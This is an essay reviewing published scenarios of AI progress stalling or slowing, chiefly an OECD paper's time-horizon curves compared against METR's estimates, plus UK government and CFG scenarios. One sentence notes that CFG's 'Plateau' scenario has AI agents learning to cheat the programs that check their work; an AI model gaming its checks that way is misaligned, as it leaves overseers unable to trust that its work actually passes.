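Several organizations have published scenarios in which AI progress slows or stops. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues is the most detailed, and far more specific than most published plateau forecasts. It describes four possibilities for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and turns each one into a curve for task length.

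The curves start from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. If progress stalls, the horizon levels off at twice its starting value, about 4.6 hours. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time. Assuming that the first doubling takes seven months, the curves give these horizons for November 2026:

| OECD scenario | Horizon in November 2026 |
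|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4.6 hours |
| Progress slows | 9 hours |
| Progress continues | 10 hours |
| Progress accelerates | 12 hours |
| METR's reported figure | About 40 hours |

All four curves gave forecasts that were too low. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had slightly exceeded the stall curve's ceiling in December 2025, two months before the paper came out but after its evidence ended in October. The newer tasks explain part of the gap, but starting the accelerating curve from GPT-5's score on METR's January 2026 tasks still gives a forecast of only 18 hours. The three curves other than the stall also stay close together for the first year or so.

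Hobbs and colleagues call the curves illustrative and acknowledge that the 10% acceleration is fairly arbitrary. They report that changing it to 30% would bring the most advanced scenario forward to 2027, while changing it to 3% would delay it to 2034. This is a good example of showing which input changes the forecast. They also stop the curves at one calendar month because they expect the time horizon to stop working as a measure beyond that.

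The paper doesn't give a probability for each scenario. The nine experts interviewed for it mostly expected 2030 to match the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, though all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The paper concludes that the evidence can't exclude anything from a plateau near the level of late 2025 to AI that broadly surpasses humans. That range is honest about the uncertainty, but it is so wide that almost no outcome in 2030 could show it to be wrong. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenarios also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the paper and that report shouldn't count as independent support for the same range.

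The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. In the slow trajectory, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. This projection has a date, but no one could score it without first deciding which tasks to count. The trajectory also describes a slowdown rather than a plateau.

The European think tank CFG gives dates and a cause in its "Plateau" scenario. By 2026, a shortage of data limits progress, AI agents learn to cheat the programs that check their work, and American investment stalls. By 2027, attention moves to smaller, cheaper models. The main predictions for 2026 have not come true, since both investment and the time horizon grew rapidly that year. CFG presented this as a possible future, not a forecast, so it hasn't made an error. But because the scenario was specific, anyone who moves the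 same plateau to 2028 has to explain why the shortage of data would stop progress then when it did not in 2026.

There is a reasonable case for scenarios without probabilities. Sarma and colleagues compare them to military planning, where planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely each one is. This works well for precautions that are cheap or useful in every scenario, but less well when preparations compete for the same money. A government choosing between a retraining program for fast automation and one for slow change would want to know whether the chance of a plateau is 5% or 40%. The OECD's nine experts could each have given a probability without agreeing on one, and the spread would have shown governments how much the experts disagreed.
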